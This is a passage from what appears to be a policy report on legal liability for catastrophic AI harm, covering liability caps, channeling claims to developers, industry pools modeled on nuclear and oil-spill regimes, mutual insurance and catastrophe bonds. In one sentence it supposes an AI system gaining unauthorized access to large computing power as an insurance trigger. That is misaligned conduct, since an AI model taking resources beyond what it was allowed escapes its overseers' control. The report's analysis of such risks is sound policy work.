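Under a test like the 1851 Act's, the developer would also lose the cap if its managers should have known about the fault. That standard is better than one based only on actual knowledge, which would reward managers for not asking about faults. It also makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer at this stage, since it holds the maintenance records and internal messages.

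The case for lifting the cap is usually strongest when a developer releases a model against internal advice. If the head of safety reports that a model failed a hacking test and the chief executive releases it anyway, that looks much like BP's decision to continue after the failed pressure test. A chief executive's decision would also count as the company's own under any of these laws. But the reasons for the objection matter, and a court should be slow to find gross negligence if nine reviewers recommended release and one objected without pointing to a failed test. If any written objection could lift a developer's cap, developers would learn to keep objections out of writing.

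### Insurers and delay

Even when an exception lifts the cap, an insurer pays no more than its policy limit. Worse for victims, very serious fault can release the insurer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana noted that under the Oil Pollution Act, a company's guarantor, often its insurer, has a defense if the company committed wilful misconduct, but not if it was grossly negligent.

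Suppose a small developer has $1 billion of its own money and $5 billion of insurance on those terms, and causes event B. Victims could collect $6 billion if the court found gross negligence, but only $1 billion if it found wilful misconduct. Their lawyers would therefore have to prove gross negligence while hoping the court did not find wilful misconduct. An AI law could avoid this by making the insurer pay victims in either case and then seek repayment from the developer.

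Uncertainty about the cap also makes it harder for developers and investors to plan. In the worked example, the developer could owe $15 billion or $40 billion for the same event, depending on how a judge viewed its conduct years later. Specific safety rules would reduce that uncertainty more than a general standard such as gross negligence, if regulators knew which precautions to require.

Victims bear most of the cost of delay. A court found BP grossly negligent more than four years after the spill. If a court took that long to decide whether a developer owed the $25 billion above its cap, and then awarded no interest, the wait would cost victims nearly $5 billion at a 5 percent interest rate. The developer's assets might also shrink in the meantime. A statute could reduce these losses by requiring the developer to pay valid claims up to the cap immediately, so that only the money above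 the cap would depend on the dispute over fault.

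## Making the model developer the only party liable

Several companies can contribute to the same AI disaster. One trains the model, another builds a product on it, a third runs it in a data center, and a customer uses it. A cap on the developer's liability does not settle whether victims can also sue the others. Some laws direct every claim, or the whole cost of every claim, to a single party. Lawyers call this channeling, and nuclear law has used it for more than 60 years.

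### Two kinds of channeling

Under legal channeling, victims can sue only one party. The Paris Convention of 1960, with mostly Western European members, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, open to countries worldwide, both direct claims to the operator of the nuclear plant. Article 3 of the Paris Convention, in the text published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, makes the operator liable for deaths, injuries and most property damage. If a faulty valve caused a meltdown, victims would sue the operator, and a court would dismiss any claim against the valve maker. Under a 1971 treaty, a company carrying nuclear material by sea owes nothing if a plant operator is already liable under either convention, according to the IAEA's *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*.

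The operator usually can't recover from anyone else what it has paid to victims, either. According to *TPL-Nuclear Operations*, by the French nuclear insurance pool Assuratome, this right of recourse remains in only a few cases.

The United States uses economic channeling, which allows lawsuits against other parties but places the cost on the operator. Victims of the faulty valve could sue its maker as well as the operator. Even if a supplier is liable, the operator pays through its insurance and an industry fund, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context*. The valve maker might still have to defend itself in court, but it wouldn't need its own nuclear insurance.

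Countries often combine channeling with strict liability and a cap, but each is a separate choice. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) lists strict liability and exclusive liability as different principles, and it describes the operator's liability amount as a minimum that member countries can exceed. Japan's 1961 law made TEPCO the only company that victims of the Fukushima accident could sue, which protected reactor suppliers such as General Electric. The law did not cap TEPCO's liability.

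| Regime | Whom victims can sue | Must they prove fault? | Cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's nuclear law | The operator | No | No |
| US nuclear law | Anyone legally responsible, but the operator's cover pays | Not in a major accident | Yes |
| Trout's proposal for AI | The developer | No | Yes |
| ARCH Act | Developers under the Act, others under ordinary law | Not against developers | No |

### Trout's case for exclusive liability

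Trout would make the developer exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The main reason is that developers are usually the least-cost avoiders, the parties that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Trout cites economic research finding that operators, the companies that run AI systems, can help prevent harm, but that their role shrinks as models become more autonomous or developers come to know much more about the models than operators do.

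Trout also argues that exclusive liability would reduce insurers' total risk, which would lower premiums and let them commit more money to the industry. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose at most $300 million in one disaster. If the developer, the deployer and the cloud provider could all be liable, the insurer might sell each of them $100 million of cover. If only the developer were then found liable, victims could collect only $100 million from the insurer. With exclusive liability, the insurer could sell the developer $300 million of cover, and victims could collect it no matter which company was at fault. Economic channeling would do the same with one policy that covered every possible defendant.

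Finally, Trout expects less litigation. Assuratome similarly says that channeling in nuclear law is meant to make compensation easier for victims. A family that can sue only one company doesn't have to work out which of four companies made the decisive mistake, or risk suing the wrong one.

### Four difficult cases

The argument about cheap prevention has a problem when a deployer removes a safeguard. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to manage its grid software, and the developer includes a step requiring a person to approve risky commands. The step costs the company $500,000 a year in staff time. Removing it adds a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of event B, the $40 billion loss, or $4 million a year in expected harm. The company has $10 billion of reachable assets. If victims could sue it, removing the step would add $1 million a year to its expected liability, so it would keep the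 step. Under exclusive developer liability, it would expect to pay nothing and would save $500,000 a year by removing the step.

The developer might still be able to prevent this cheaply by making the step impossible to remove, or by cutting off customers who removed it. That is realistic when the model runs on the developer's servers, but much less so when it runs on the customer's. Trout is probably right that the deployer's role shrinks as models become more autonomous, but a deployer with a small role may still be able to take the cheapest precaution. Trout's other arguments are strong here, since one insurance policy would cover the loss and the victims would know whom to sue.

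Victims lose almost no compensation under exclusive liability when the wrongdoer is a criminal user, because a terrorist rarely has money to pay them. Exclusive liability also gives the developer an incentive to prevent harm by screening users and blocking dangerous requests, whereas the threat of a damages suit won't stop a terrorist. However, the law has to state clearly that the developer remains liable despite the crime.

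Nuclear laws differ on whether operators must pay for accidents caused by terrorism. Under India's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (Gazette of India, 2025), the central government pays instead of the operator. The Paris Convention exempts operators for war and insurrection but not for terrorism. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should stay responsible for harm from their systems even when others misuse them, because nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to maintain adequate security. That precedent supports holding careless developers liable, but it is weaker support for strict liability because it depends on a security failure.

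When a model's weights are openly released, it can be unclear who counts as the developer. Suppose a start-up downloads the weights, trains the model to stop refusing requests for help with hacking, and publishes the result. If the law channels liability to the original developer, the start-up has no financial reason to hold back, and the original developer can't monitor or recall the copies. Channeling liability to the start-up instead may leave victims with a single defendant that has only $50 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. The local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled.

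The ARCH Act would put most of this risk on the original developer. A start-up that modified the weights using less compute than the bill's threshold would owe nothing under the Act.

Under India's nuclear liability law, an operator that sends nuclear material remains liable until another operator accepts liability in writing or takes custody of the material. This looks like a useful precedent for AI, but a nuclear operator needs a licence and generally has to carry insurance, whereas anyone can download published model weights. An AI law could let liability pass to a company that modified a model only if that company had registered and shown it could pay compensation.

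Exclusive liability works worst when several developers' agents cause a harm together. Suppose agents from three developers, each trading electricity for a different customer, react to one another's bids and cause a blackout. Any of the developers might have prevented it, and it isn't obvious which could have done so at the lowest cost. Victims would know to sue a developer, but not which one. An insurer that covered all three would still face three claims from the same event.

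The Indian law makes operators jointly and severally liable when nobody can separate the damage each one caused, but it limits their combined liability to the amount in its schedule of caps. If an AI law copied this with a $15 billion cap, victims of a $40 billion blackout would receive at most $15 billion. With a separate $15 billion cap for each developer, they could recover the whole loss. The ARCH Act's joint liability covers developers that contributed to the same model or its predecessors. It doesn't clearly cover developers whose separate models interact, so courts would have to apply ordinary causation rules.

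### The ARCH Act's exemptions

The ARCH Act looks like exclusive liability because it makes developers strictly liable and exempts nearly everyone else. The exempt parties include deployers, companies that build a model into their products, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of datasets and tools, universities and ordinary users.

But the bill exempts these parties only from liability "under this Act." It preserves their liability under any other law, and separately preserves claims for negligence, product liability and fraud. Victims could still sue the electricity company that removed the approval step, although they would have to prove negligence.

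Whether victims would sue other companies depends on how much of the loss the developer could pay. In event B, the developer in the worked example could pay the full $40 billion and victims would not have to prove fault, so they would have little reason to sue the electricity company as well. In event C, the $1 trillion loss, the developer could pay only 6 percent, and victims would sue every solvent company they could plausibly blame. The preserved claims would help victims when they most needed the money, but would do little to make deployers careful about disasters that the developer could afford.

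The developer would have more reason than the victims to pursue a careless deployer, but the bill makes this difficult. It expressly lets a developer recover part of its payment only from other developers, and its ban on reimbursement clauses prevents the developer from securing repayment by contract. The Future of Life Institute included the ban because developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to customers who can do little to test or safeguard the models. This justifies protecting a small hospital, but hardly a large company that deliberately switched off a safeguard. A developer might argue that ordinary state law still entitles it to a contribution from a negligent deployer, since the bill preserves existing remedies, but the text leaves this unclear.

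### India's experiment with supplier liability

For 15 years, India's 2010 Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act let nuclear operators recover money from their suppliers. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. Mondaq's *India's nuclear sector opens for business* reports that the legislators who wrote the act wanted to ensure that suppliers could not use corporate shells to avoid liability after a nuclear accident.

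Under the 2010 law, the operator paid victims up to a cap, which was ₹15 billion for the largest plants. It could then seek to recover this money if a written contract allowed it or if an individual had caused the accident intentionally. The law added a third ground, which the nuclear conventions lack. According to the text in Frontline's *Provisions of the Act* (2015), the operator could recover its money if the accident resulted from an act of the supplier, including supplying defective equipment or "sub-standard services." Under a separate section, the Act applied in addition to other laws, so suppliers also had reason to fear direct claims from victims.

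Foreign suppliers largely stayed away. CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that they considered the risk commercially unviable. The Obama administration tried to solve this in 2015 with an insurance pool, but companies objected to the cost of the insurance and the remaining liability. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls suppliers' "open ended liability" a key factor in their reluctance.

It was probably not the only factor. Kumar (2026), in *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?*, counts at least six foreign-backed projects in the first wave of agreements after 2008, including six very large French reactors at Jaitapur, and notes that protests soon began. Nuclear power was also expensive. Russia's state-owned nuclear company continued to supply reactors for the Kudankulam plant.

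The uncertainty may have mattered more than the amount at stake. If an operator could recover only what it had paid to victims, a supplier risked about $180 million at the exchange rate CSIS uses, which a large reactor company could survive. But claims under other laws had no such limit, and a supplier could not easily insure against them.

India's Parliament replaced the law in December 2025 (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). Under the new law, known as the SHANTI Act, an operator can no longer seek recourse on the ground of a supplier's acts. It can recover money only under a written contract or after an individual's intentional act. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) explains that the Act makes the operator exclusively liable and doubles the highest cap to ₹30 billion. CSIS warns that the caps may still be too low for a catastrophic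 accident.

It is too early to know whether suppliers will return. CMS INDUSLAW's *SHANTI Act, 2025* (2026) said in January that the law was not yet in force, and World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reported in August that the government was seeking comments on draft rules. The American nuclear industry was preparing a detailed response, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026).

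India's Supreme Court could also change the bargain. In a case before it in August 2026, the petitioners argued that low caps would encourage operators to cut corners. The Indian Express' *Are courts precluded from granting fair compensation for nuclear mishaps* quotes the chief justice as saying that "only because Parliament imposed a cap, it does not bar the courts." This was a remark during a hearing, not a ruling, and the court asked the government to respond. Roy's *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents* reports that the petition also challenges suppliers' exemption from liability.

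### Using recourse to keep deployers careful

India's experience supports defining recourse narrowly, but it doesn't show that recourse is always a mistake. Suppose an AI law let victims sue only the developer, and let the developer recover its payments from a deployer that had knowingly disabled a documented safeguard. If the electricity company's removal of the approval step led to event B, the developer would pay victims $40 billion and collect $10 billion from the electricity company. The electricity company would again expect to pay $1 million a year for removing the step, so it would spend the $500,000 to keep it.

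This would bring back some duplicate insurance, because deployers would want cover against the developer's claims. A legislature could limit the recourse to hold down the cost of this insurance, but a low limit would remove the incentive. In this example, the electricity company would keep the step only if it could owe more than $5 billion.

The law could instead leave recourse to contracts, as India now does. Contracts can fit each deployment, and a developer can offer a lower price to a customer that accepts more risk. But a powerful developer could use them to push its liability onto small customers, and customers with enough bargaining power could refuse any recourse. A statute that allowed recourse only for specific acts, such as disabling a safeguard, would avoid both problems.

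### When the only defendant cannot pay

Recourse can work badly for victims if the developer's liability is capped. Suppose the cap is $15 billion. After event B, the developer pays victims $15 billion and recovers $10 billion from the electricity company, so its net cost is $5 billion. The victims are still short $25 billion. If they could have sued the electricity company themselves, its $10 billion would have gone to them.

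Under the Indian law, an operator can seek recourse once it has paid the compensation required under its own cap. Victims have some protection because the government is liable for losses above that cap. An AI law without similar government liability should let the developer seek recourse only after victims have received full compensation.

Exclusive liability can cost victims even more if the developer becomes insolvent. Suppose event C happens partly because a technology company with $300 billion of reachable assets deployed the model negligently. If victims could sue both that company and the developer, they could collect up to $360 billion, or 36 cents for each dollar lost. If they could sue only the developer, they would collect 6 cents. If the developer were small, they would collect almost nothing, however rich its customers were.

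Channeling is therefore much easier to defend when compensation is guaranteed. The Paris Convention requires operators to carry insurance or other financial security for their liability. A legislature could make the AI developer the only defendant up to the amount guaranteed by its insurance and any public or industry fund, and let victims sue negligent deployers and other companies for the rest. Insurers would then face overlapping claims only in disasters where losses exceeded the guaranteed amount.

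## Developer funds and industry pools

If the law makes the developer the only defendant, victims depend on one company's money. An industry pool could add money from the developer's competitors. American nuclear operators have had to help pay for one another's accidents since the 1970s, and most proposals for an AI industry pool copy that arrangement.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, insurers would not cover the losses a serious nuclear accident might cause. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure money would be available to the public and to remove an obstacle to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 draft report for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues. The operator of a large reactor bought $60 million of insurance, the most that insurers would then sell, and the government promised up to $500 million more. These made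 up the $560 million cap that the Supreme Court upheld in 1978.

Taxpayers carried most of the risk under this arrangement. In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal promise with retrospective assessments, contributions that operators owe only after an accident. If an accident cost more than the plant's insurance covered, every operator would owe up to $5 million for each of its large reactors. The pool grew as utilities opened more plants. By 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so the pool could raise $400 million, and insurers were selling $160 million of cover. Together these provided $560 million without federal money, and the government's promise for large reactors ended.

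Reactors below 100 megawatts kept the older arrangement, which the NRC describes as a combination of private insurance and up to $500 million of federal indemnity, with a total limit of $560 million.

The table shows what a large reactor's accident would make available now, using amounts from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Maximum contribution | Total for one accident |
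|---|---|---|
| Insurance at the site of the accident | $500 million per site | $500 million |
| Retrospective assessments | About $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge if that is not enough | About $7.9 million for each reactor | About $750 million |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The insurance covers a whole site, however many reactors it has. NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* explains that the agency raised the amount from $450 million to match the most that insurers will sell. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk. A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the cover.

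According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pool charges every large reactor equally, so a company with ten reactors generally owes ten times as much as a company with one. The eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* limits the yearly charge to $24.7 million per reactor for one accident. The pool could therefore collect only about $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to collect the full $15 billion.

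Operators owe nothing above the total in the table. Congress has committed to consider further relief, but no federal fund exists to pay for an accident at a large reactor. TEPCO's compensation for Fukushima, roughly $80 billion, is about five times the American total.

### Payments after Three Mile Island

The most expensive test of the Act came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million of cover, and money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses and asked people to return what they did not spend. Some people returned money, several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over local economic losses.

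The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The NRC puts total claims and legal costs at about $71 million, roughly half of the available insurance. Operators have therefore never had to pay a retrospective assessment. The accident is good evidence that an insurer with staff and money in place can help people within days, but it can't show whether dozens of companies would pay billions of dollars for a competitor's disaster.

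### Proposals to copy the nuclear layers

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sketch a three-layer tower for AI catastrophes. Conventional insurers would pay first, frontier developers would jointly pay for the next layer, and the government would pay above that. CSIS recommends a version of this tower and describes the amounts as roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues call their proportions illustrative, so the figures are not an estimate of what victims would need.

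Both proposals are modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Trout and colleagues put the operators' pool at about $13 billion, a figure that probably predates the 2023 inflation adjustment. They also say the government covers a third layer, which overstates its commitment under federal law for large reactors. CSIS thinks nobody can set the federal layer responsibly without better data on losses.

Many of the people behind these ideas have a commercial interest in them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the July 2026 report, is a start-up that works with insurers to price and sell AI cover. Its co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, the risk modeler Moody's, and two possible members of the pool, Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers and brokers would earn money from compulsory cover, and developers could gain from a liability cap.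 The report notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim and don't speak for their employers. One co-author, Weil, favors higher punitive damages than most developers would accept.

Cristian Trout, whose earlier research also proposed an industry mutual, now works for AIUC but completed that research before joining and without the company's financial support. CSIS doesn't sell insurance, but its proposal takes its amounts from the AIUC report, so it isn't independent evidence that those amounts are right.

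### A $25.5 billion tower

Suppose a law required the developer in the worked example to keep a $500 million fund of its own. The developer and four others would split losses above that amount equally, up to $5 billion each, and would owe nothing more.

| | Loss | Developer at fault pays | Other four pay | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | 100 percent |
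| Event B | $40 billion | $5.5 billion | $20 billion | 64 percent |
| Event C | $1 trillion | $5.5 billion | $20 billion | 2.6 percent |

The developer's expected payment falls from $86 million a year under uncapped liability to about $22 million. The other four together bear $46 million a year of its risk, or $11.5 million each.

Victims of the two larger disasters collect less under the scheme than they would without it. An uncapped developer could pay for all of event B and 6 percent of event C. In event C, the pool adds $20 billion from other companies, but under the cap the developer at fault keeps $54.5 billion that a court could otherwise have taken. If the developer had only $10 billion, however, victims of event B would collect 64 percent of their loss from the tower, compared with 25 percent under ordinary liability. Victims therefore gain less from an industry pool, and lose more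 from a cap on the developer's own liability, when the developer at fault is rich.

The tower also changes who gains from precaution. The $10 million testing program that halves the probability of event B would save the developer $2.75 million a year and the other four companies a combined $10 million. The total savings of $12.75 million exceed the program's cost, but none of the five would pay for it alone, so somebody has to act for the group.

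A pool could solve this by charging each developer in advance for the claims it was likely to cause. If the pool reduced the developer's charge to reflect the value of the testing program, the developer would save the whole $12.75 million and would buy the program. Equal assessments, like those in the nuclear pool, don't reward safer members in this way.

Even perfect pricing would give the five companies little incentive to make event C less likely. Halving its probability would save society $50 million a year but save the companies less than $1.3 million, because the pool would pay such a small part of the loss.

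### Sharing only the unpaid part

An industry pool doesn't have to limit what the company at fault owes. Under shared residual liability, the rest of the industry has to contribute only after that company runs out of money. Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) discusses this arrangement. Trout and colleagues list it among their possible solutions and argue that developers, who already share a reputation, would have another reason to police one another if they also shared a legal debt.

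If the other four developers owed at most $5 billion each, victims of event B would receive their full $40 billion from the developer at fault. Victims of event C would receive $80 billion, or 8 percent of their losses. The expected payment of the developer at fault would stay at $86 million a year. When that developer has plenty of money, this arrangement provides better compensation and better incentives than the $25.5 billion tower.

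However, the other four would pay only in event C, so their expected cost would be $2 million a year and they would have little financial reason to watch for event B. Victims might also have to wait while a court established that the developer had run out of money. A legislature could avoid that delay by having the pool pay immediately and then recover what it could from the developer.

Removing the $5 billion limit would raise more money but put the whole industry at risk. If each of the five companies had $60 billion, victims of event C could collect $300 billion, and one disaster could bankrupt four companies that had nothing to do with it. Some of them might reasonably stop building frontier models to avoid that risk. That would be a benefit if the industry's risks exceeded its value, but it would also penalize careful companies.

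### A mutual or a compulsory insurer

Trout would start by requiring insurance only from the few developers at the frontier and only for catastrophic harms, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. Policies could not exclude risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and a developer could not buy the cover from a captive, an insurer it owns. A $2 billion policy would pay for all of event A but only 5 percent of event B and 0.2 percent of event C.

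The ordinary insurance market probably couldn't supply even this. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that the market would probably fail for limits well above $500 million.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Frontier developers would insure one another, and any surplus would go back to them. The alternative is a joint underwriting association, through which a government compels ordinary insurers to share a risk they would rather avoid. The association would probably charge more than a mutual and have less expertise in the technology. Trout suggests letting developers form a mutual while threatening to create the association if they don't.

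Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points to the nuclear industry as a precedent for both joint underwriting, through American Nuclear Insurers, and mutual insurance, through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

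This is encouraging evidence that people with money at stake can estimate a rare risk. But a reactor runs for decades with the same basic design, while developers replace frontier models within months, so an AI mutual would have much less time to learn about each model.

Trout also observes that nearly all the most prominent cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. A plausible explanation is that members know the technology and benefit from one another's precautions. But a list of prominent successes leaves out any mutuals that failed to make their members safer.

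The liability rule would affect the insurer's incentives. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If one mutual insurer covered every frontier developer, it could keep claims down by keeping every member at or above a low common standard, and it would have less reason to raise that standard. Trout therefore prefers to combine the mutual with strict liability.

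A mutual's ability to pay is also limited by its members' contributions and any reinsurance it can buy. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to use traditional insurers' expertise but don't expect those insurers to provide most of its capital.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that they buy catastrophe bonds from a separate legal entity, which would keep their money in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, the entity would use the money for compensation. Otherwise, the investors would get it back.

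The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would demand an extra return of four to six times that amount because nobody knows the real risk. The bonds would therefore cost 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide about $350 million to $500 million. AI Frontiers suggests that the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only one-eighth of event B. At the same prices, replacing the five developers' $25 billion pool with bonds would cost them $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year.

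Bonds have one clear advantage over retrospective assessments because the money exists before the disaster and would not shrink if the developer became insolvent the next day.

The hard part is defining when investors lose their money. A court judgment is an accurate trigger but can take years. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a large amount of computing power, would allow faster payment but could release the money when no one was hurt or withhold it after a real catastrophe. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid disputes over which developer was responsible but weaken each developer's incentive to take care.

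To strengthen incentives, the proposal would make developers with poor safety ratings pay investors more. This could reward precautions long before any disaster. But it would require an independent rating that reflected real danger, and a developer might find it cheaper to raise its rating than to improve safety.

An AI disaster would probably reduce the value of technology shares, so investors could lose money on their bonds and their other holdings at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that they could also bet against those shares. It argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be a warning that the risk was higher than developers assumed, but it could also mean that investors did not understand the bonds. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market and that selling them still requires a costly risk assessment.

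### INPO, NEIL and peer pressure

The strongest argument for an industry pool is that companies that share the cost of damages will make one another more careful. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators set up after Three Mile Island, inspects plants with teams that include engineers from other companies. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so a careless manager can be embarrassed in front of them.

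NEIL adds a financial penalty by considering INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. It covers damage to its members' own plants, not harm to the public, and the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance for each site. Plant damage can cost an operator more than harm to the public does. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what insurers paid to people outside the plant.

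*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the nuclear industry's self-regulation, describes INPO's best-known intervention, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant for years, but its managers had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and senior executives left. Peer pressure eventually worked, but it was much more effective after the NRC had closed the plant.

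There is little historical evidence that the retrospective pool itself made operators police one another. The pool had existed for four years before the accident that led to INPO, and an assessment of $5 million per reactor was small compared with the risk of losing a plant or public support for nuclear power. Trout partly credits insurers with a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents. They probably deserve some credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so the insurers' separate effect is hard to measure.

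### Policing among rivals

Frontier developers would have a much stronger reason than nuclear operators to monitor one another. In the worked example, each developer would pay a fifth of any claim on the pool, while the owner of one nuclear reactor would pay about 1 percent. Five companies could also meet regularly and get to know one another's senior researchers. But it would be easier for them to agree to overlook one another's failings, and harder to expel a member that contributed a fifth of the money.

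Differences in developers' size are a greater problem. A $5 billion assessment would be a manageable expense for Alphabet but might destroy a start-up. The nuclear pool mostly avoids this by charging per reactor, but AI has no unit as natural as that. Contributions could instead be based on revenue or training compute. If voting rights in a mutual also depended on contributions, the largest developer might gain control over the inspection of its smaller rivals.

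Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost little by teaching one another how to run a plant safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret. Trout suggests developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done. But an engineer who inspected a competitor's unreleased model would learn valuable secrets, so the mutual would probably need its own permanent inspectors, with strict limits on what they could tell its members.

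Competition could also distort the inspectors' decisions. In the worked example, each rival would save $2.5 million a year if the developer halved the risk of event B, but might earn far more by delaying the developer's next product. A rival could therefore support a strict inspection to cause a delay rather than to reduce the risk.

Competitors may follow the nuclear example without making their safety body independent, as the oil industry did. The national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster called for a safety institute modeled on INPO and independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group. In 2011 the industry instead set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside that group.

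Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, because an agreement among rivals not to release a dangerous model might look like an illegal agreement to limit supply. Trout argues that a mutual would have some protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer membership.

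The exemption applies only to the business of insurance, and a court might decide that collective limits on releasing models go beyond it. Compulsory insurance would also increase the danger to competition, because a mutual could then keep its members' new rivals out of the market by refusing to cover them. A statute that created the pool should state which safety decisions its members may take together, require the mutual to publish its membership criteria, and let rejected developers appeal to a regulator.

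### Failures at several companies, and members that can't pay

According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. This concentration is less of a problem for a pool of developers than for an insurer that covers their customers. A single fault could bring the insurer thousands of claims, whereas the pool would face one very large claim against one member.

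A pool would struggle more with a fault that several developers share. Suppose attackers discovered a way to defeat the safeguards on all five companies' models and used it to cause a $40 billion loss through each, $200 billion in total. If the law treated this as one event, the five companies' own funds and their joint pool would provide $27.5 billion, or 14 percent of the loss. If it treated the attacks as five events, each company would owe up to $25.5 billion. Victims could then receive 64 percent of the loss, $100 billion more than under the single-event definition, provided that every company could pay.

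Retrospective assessments are especially risky for an AI pool because they fall due when the industry is weakest. A nuclear operator can usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere. But if a government suspended all frontier models after a catastrophe, every member of an AI pool could lose revenue in the same month it was billed.

The nuclear rules offer some protection against members that don't pay. Each year an operator must show the NRC a guarantee, such as a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or accounts showing that it could raise the money within three months. The regulations in the eCFR also let the NRC pay on an operator's behalf and take a legal claim over its property. An operator that can afford to repay the NRC but refuses can lose its license.

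AI developers have no such license to lose, and one default would shrink their pool far more. The failure of one single-reactor company would remove about 1 percent of the nuclear pool, while in the worked example, losing one of the other four developers would reduce the money for event B from $25.5 billion to $20.5 billion, so victims would receive 51 percent instead of 64 percent. It would make sense to require start-ups to set aside cash or buy a bank guarantee in advance, while letting the richest companies rely on their accounts. If a bank charged 1 percent a year, a $5 billion guarantee would cost a start-up $50 million annually, more than twice the developer's expected liability under the tower.

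### Making customers contribute

An industry pool can also collect money from the companies that buy a risky service. International law does this for oil tanker spills. The shipowner and its insurer pay up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage. Above that, victims can claim from an international fund financed by companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Most of these companies are refineries and other large users of oil.

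The fund could not pay every claim in full after the tanker *Prestige* broke apart off northwestern Spain in November 2002, spilling about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil that polluted the Spanish and French coasts. Only about €171.5 million was available, including roughly €23 million from the shipowner's side. The fund therefore initially paid 15 percent of each accepted loss, and later raised this to 30 percent.

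Spanish courts eventually put the losses at about €1.4 billion, including environmental and moral damage that the fund does not cover. The available money was about 12 percent of that amount. The courts also held the ship's insurer liable for up to $1 billion, but the insurer fought the judgment in the English courts for years.

Governments had been discussing a larger fund since another tanker, the *Erika*, sank in 1999. They agreed on one six months after the *Prestige* disaster. It took effect in 2005 and could not pay for earlier spills. Its member countries now have access to a total of 750 million SDRs per spill, or about $1 billion.

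Oil receivers contribute according to how much oil they receive, so a refinery that hires safer tankers pays the same as one that doesn't. The separate American oil spill fund, which relies on a per-barrel tax, has a similar weakness. Trout argues that national compensation funds of this kind encourage carelessness more than any other form of insurance, and make sense only alongside strict safety regulation. For tankers, inspections and construction rules provide much of that regulation.

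A customer levy could add money to an AI pool without depending on a few developers. In event B, the $25.5 billion tower leaves $14.5 billion unpaid. If businesses spent $300 billion a year on frontier models, a 5 percent levy would cover that shortfall by raising $15 billion in a year. The levy would raise much less if customers stopped using the models after the disaster. A smaller charge collected in advance would avoid that problem. Charging more for models that did badly in independent safety tests would also give customers a reason to choose safer ones.

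## Government backstops above the industry's money

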